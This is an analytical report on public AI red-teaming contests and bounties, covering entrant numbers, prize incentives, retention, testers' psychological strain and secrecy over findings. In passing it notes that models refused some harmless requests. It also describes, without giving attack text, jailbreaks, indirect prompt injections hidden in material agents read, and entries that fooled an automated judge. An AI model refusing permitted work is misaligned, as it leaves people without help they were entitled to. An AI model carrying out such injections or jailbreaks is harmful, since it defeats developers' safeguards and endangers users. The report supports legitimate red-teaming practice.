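Government testers are employees, so their reporting is not voluntary in the sense used here. They matter to voluntary reporters mainly because they judge and receive findings. In the contests described below, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ruled on appeals and helped to design the scoring. It and its US counterpart, CAISI, received all the data from the later contest, whereas each developer got only the attacks on its own models and on models that anyone can download. The institutes can therefore see failures across developers,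 much as NASA sees them across airlines. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, values such contests because they show how systems hold up against people actively inventing new attacks.

### Entrants, attempts and prizes

The hacker conference DEF CON hosted public red-teaming events in August 2023 and August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the second, in which participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a much larger contest with the UK institute to test AI agents, which can take actions such as sending email. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyses that contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a successor from late 2025, in which participants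 had to hide their attacks in material that an agent reads.

| | DEF CON 2024 | Gray Swan, spring 2025 | Gray Swan, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 2 days | 30 days | 3 weeks |
| Entrants | 495 | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | Not published | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Entries or reports for judging | 200 | Not published | 67,634 |
| Successful | Not published | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $7,400 paid, of $10,000 | $171,800 | $40,000 |
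| Prize money per entrant | $15 | $86 | $86 |

Successes are not comparable across contests or with bug reports. At DEF CON, participants had to argue in a report, with evidence, that the model violated its documentation. In the Gray Swan contests, a success was a single attack that passed judging, and many of the successful attacks were close variants of each other.

Counts of entrants also overstate how many people do much testing. At DEF CON, at least 295 of the 495 entrants filed no report, unless some people filed jointly. In spring 2025, about 8% of entrants (161 people) won money. Later that year, most models attracted only 130 to 160 of the 464 entrants each, and Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. They identified five families of attack that worked in several scenarios with little change, and four of these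 each came from a single person. Bounty records show a similar divide between a few productive participants and the rest.

The prize pool and the number of entrants both fell by 77% from the first Gray Swan contest to the second. The smaller prize pool may explain the drop in entrants, but the second contest was also shorter and had stricter rules, and two contests are too few to tell which change was responsible. Money seems to have had less influence on how hard people tried once they had entered. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) reports 370,724 submissions from 621 registered participants, or about 600 each, for total prizes of $10,000. Entrants in Gray Swan's later contest made about 585 attempts each, for more than five times as much prize money per person. The comparison is rough because people may have automated some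 attempts and the organizers may have counted them differently.

In the late 2025 contest, successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model. Entrants were not running out of flaws after three weeks, whereas hunters in software bounties find each further bug harder to discover. But this result compares successes with attempts, not with time, so it does not show whether people were dropping out. A few enthusiasts could have made most of the attempts in the final week.

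No organiser seems to have published what share of entrants come back for another contest. A steady total would not reveal this, because newcomers could be replacing everyone who leaves. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the developer Reflection, Gray Swan repeated the late 2025 contest in early 2026 and again in April, June, July and August. A three-week public bounty with large prizes followed. Entrants need accounts, so Gray Swan could work out what share of the first 464 entered each later round.

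### What ends when a contest ends

Contests give entrants a deadline, a fresh set of targets and an almost immediate verdict, all of which ordinary reporting channels lack. The organisers of the spring 2025 contest added new tasks each week, which gave people a reason to return within the month. Entrants who disagreed with the automated judges could appeal for a review by a stronger model and then by a person at the UK institute. The fast verdicts and the appeals addressed bounty hunters' most common complaints, which are slow replies and disappointing decisions.

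All of this stops on the closing date. Entrants may not know which company to contact about a later finding, because organisers hid the models' names to keep people from favouring particular targets. Hiding the names makes the comparison between models fairer, but it prevents entrants from building a relationship with a developer or checking whether its next release is better.

Even a challenge that draws many entrants can produce few long-term reporters. If 2,000 entrants started using a developer's ordinary reporting channel and only a tenth of active users continued each month, two would remain after three months.

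Contests could still help with retention if organisers asked entrants, while their interest was high, whether a developer may contact them later about joining a permanent channel. Gray Swan has also tried to fill the gaps between large contests with a weekly set of challenges and some long-running ones that people can attempt in their free time. An organiser could randomly invite half of a contest's entrants to such a series and compare how many valid findings each half reports over the next six months.

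The DEF CON event provides the most detailed account of why one tester kept going. A security engineer began by submitting single prompts that made OLMo produce harmful output. He became frustrated when the judges rejected them because they wanted evidence of a systematic flaw. The judges then introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples alongside $500 awards for systematic ones, and he won some of the small awards. At the end of the first day they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, which frustrated him again. After several conversations with the judges, he learned to demonstrate broader failures and won two $500 awards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all payouts.

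McGregor and colleagues believe that he would not have persisted without the early $50 awards. This is weak evidence, because he is one person and they were paying him. The conversations may have mattered just as much. Still, his experience is evidence against the worry that small payments put people off, perhaps because he had come to a contest expecting to compete for money and took a small award as a sign that he was getting closer.

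The judges withdrew the $50 awards for single jailbreaks because people could mass-produce such jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues recommend recognising these examples but setting limits. One simple limit would be to pay each person for only their first few, since the first payments do most to encourage a beginner.

Participants at DEF CON could also see their reports lead to changes. One researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong, although its documentation seemed to support this use. The organisers changed the documentation during the event to rule out this use, whereas few bounty hunters see a result within two days. Running the event this way took a lot of work. The judges treated each report as a small scientific paper, experts were available to answer legal questions, and volunteers helped participants improve rejected reports. A developer could not offer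 this to everyone all year, but it might offer one conversation to each person whose first report it rejects.

### Hourly pay, prizes and retainers

Hourly pay rewards people for turning up and being thorough. A tester who spends ten hours without finding a serious flaw earns as much as one who finds three, so she has no reason to exaggerate. The developer can also learn from her failed attempts where the model is strong. But she earns nothing extra for a brilliant finding, and the work lasts only as long as the contract.

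Organisers can choose which kinds of success to reward with prizes. In spring 2025, Gray Swan gave prizes for the most successes, for being first to break a particular model, for pointing out harmless requests that models refused, and for a newcomer's first success. Rewarding quantity produces a lot of data but encourages near-copies. Zou and colleagues found entries that satisfied the automated judge while missing the point of the task.

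Prizes are a poor source of income for most entrants. In the spring 2025 contest, about 92% of entrants received nothing, and the winners averaged $1,067. If entrants spent an average of ten hours each, the prize pool came to less than $9 an hour. By comparison, a job advertisement for an in-house *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* at OpenAI offers $158,400 to $320,000 a year, or roughly $76 to $154 an hour for full-time work, plus equity.

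The comparison matters most for scarce experts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offers $25,000 to the first vetted tester who finds one prompt that defeats the model's safeguards on all five of its biology questions. OpenAI may give smaller awards at its discretion. A tester who thinks she has a 5% chance of being first can expect $1,250, or about 16 hours' pay at the lower end of the in-house salary. If she cared only about money, she would stop after that many hours. A contest like this suits people who are confident of winning or who enjoy the problem, but it will probably lose cautious specialists who would have worked steadily for an hourly fee.

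Contests can also help entrants' careers. The top ten in spring 2025 won fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. Someone hired this way will disappear from the contest records but may keep finding flaws for years, so counting returning entrants could understate how many people continue the work.

A retainer is a regular fee for staying available, and it is the only one of these payments that directly rewards someone for not leaving. Members of OpenAI's network earn money only when they join a project, so they are not on retainer. The $171,800 prize pool would have paid 50 testers about $286 a month for a year. That is too little to live on, but it could keep good testers in touch with a developer and give them a reason to answer when a new model is ready. No one has published a trial of retainers for outside red-teamers, and developers could easily end up paying people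 who have lost interest. Combining a small retainer with hourly pay during campaigns and a bonus for exceptional findings would limit that risk.

### The strain of disturbing material

Red-teamers may have to read and deliberately produce material about child abuse, violence or suicide. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and call for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

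There is little research on how often red-teaming causes harm. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (*AURA*, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI systems, only nine of whom did red-teaming. They also interviewed 22 people, including seven red-teamers, and discussed their recommendations in workshops with 14 people.

Participants described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep, constant alertness to danger, and distress from acting against their own values. One had to study white supremacist blogs to learn their writing style. Some felt worse about themselves as they got better at producing harmful output. If this is common, it is a serious problem for retention, because the most skilled testers would be the most likely to leave.

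The survey also gives reasons for caution. On average, participants rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. People with more hours of exposure a week slept worse (correlation 0.36), as did those who worked longer at a stretch (0.43). These figures cover the whole sample, most of whom were moderators. The red-teamers had a median of 15 hours of exposure a week and 1.5 hours at a stretch, compared with 3.5 hours at a stretch for the whole sample. So red-teamers may suffer less from long exposure and more from having to play the attacker.

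The researchers recruited people who were red-teaming at the time, mostly as full-time employees. They therefore missed anyone who had quit because of the strain, as well as most volunteers and contest entrants. No study here followed red-teamers over time to see who left.

Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, did not survey anyone. They looked at how actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators protect themselves, and adapted those methods for red-teamers:

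- Testers can use routines that separate them from the role they play, such as a different computer profile for attacks.
- They can meet other testers afterwards to talk about how the work felt as well as which attacks succeeded.
- Managers can vary assignments so that nobody spends months on one kind of harm.
- Companies can pay current and former testers to support their colleagues.
- Companies can regularly tell testers which safety features came from their work.

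These are sensible ideas, but nobody has yet shown that they work for red-teamers. The best evidence is for talking to colleagues. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which content moderators who talked to colleagues were less distressed, while those who used counselling were not detectably better off. The most distressed people may be the most likely to seek counselling, so this result does not show that counselling fails. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, five of the nine red-teamers had used professional support, compared with 48 of all 67 participants, but nine is too few to show that red-teamers avoid it.

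The last suggestion on the list is feedback closure, proposed for a different reason. Moderators felt most motivated when they learned that they had helped someone, but they seldom found out. If red-teamers react the same way, telling them about a fix could encourage them to return and make disturbing work easier to bear.

Contracts can interfere with these protections. Many red-teamers work project by project and get no health insurance from the company, and secrecy agreements make people afraid to discuss their work. Pendse and colleagues suggest that these agreements may not cover testers' feelings, which would let people from different companies support each other. A developer could remove the doubt by adding a sentence to the contract that says testers may discuss how the work affects them.

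Contest entrants have even less protection. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes that volunteers depend on what organisers choose to provide. Entrants can stop whenever they like, but a prize for the most successes encourages them to keep going. Organisers could let entrants hide whole categories of disturbing tasks and still compete for prizes. Researchers are still working out good practice. *Human Expertise for AI Red-Teaming and Scalable Evaluation* (Qian, Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 2026) announced a workshop to set goals for humane red-teaming as companies automate more of it.

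### Secrecy, credit and news of fixes

Developers want secrecy because publishing a working jailbreak is dangerous, but also for commercial reasons, since testers often see products that competitors do not know about. Ahmad and colleagues add that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. Developers also have a practical reason to keep access short, since an unfinished version may need its own technical support and soon goes out of date.

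Like the terms of Anthropic's jailbreak program, these terms mean that testers get less credit and learn less. Members of OpenAI's network can still publish their own research, but their work on a project can stay confidential indefinitely. The stricter terms of OpenAI's biology bounty make every prompt, answer, finding and communication confidential, so a tester who thinks that OpenAI wrongly rejected her entry may be unable to show anyone the exchange.

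The Gray Swan contests show that some findings can be published while others are withheld. Dziemian and colleagues published totals for each model and 95 attacks that had worked on a downloadable model but not on any closed one. They shared the more dangerous attacks only with the developers and governments. A developer could also set a date to review whether a finding's details still need to be secret.

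Secrecy is a much weaker reason for not telling testers about fixes. Testers already know the flaws they reported, and the agreements they signed would cover the reply. If developers worry that explaining a fix would help people get around it, they can say only that it exists.

A developer that has turned a tester's prompts into automated tests can do even better by running them on the finished model and telling her, for instance, that 37 of her 40 no longer work. It would have to run each prompt several times, because Dziemian and colleagues found that many successful attacks failed when they retried them on the same, unchanged model. The three prompts that still work would also give the developer a good reason to invite her back.
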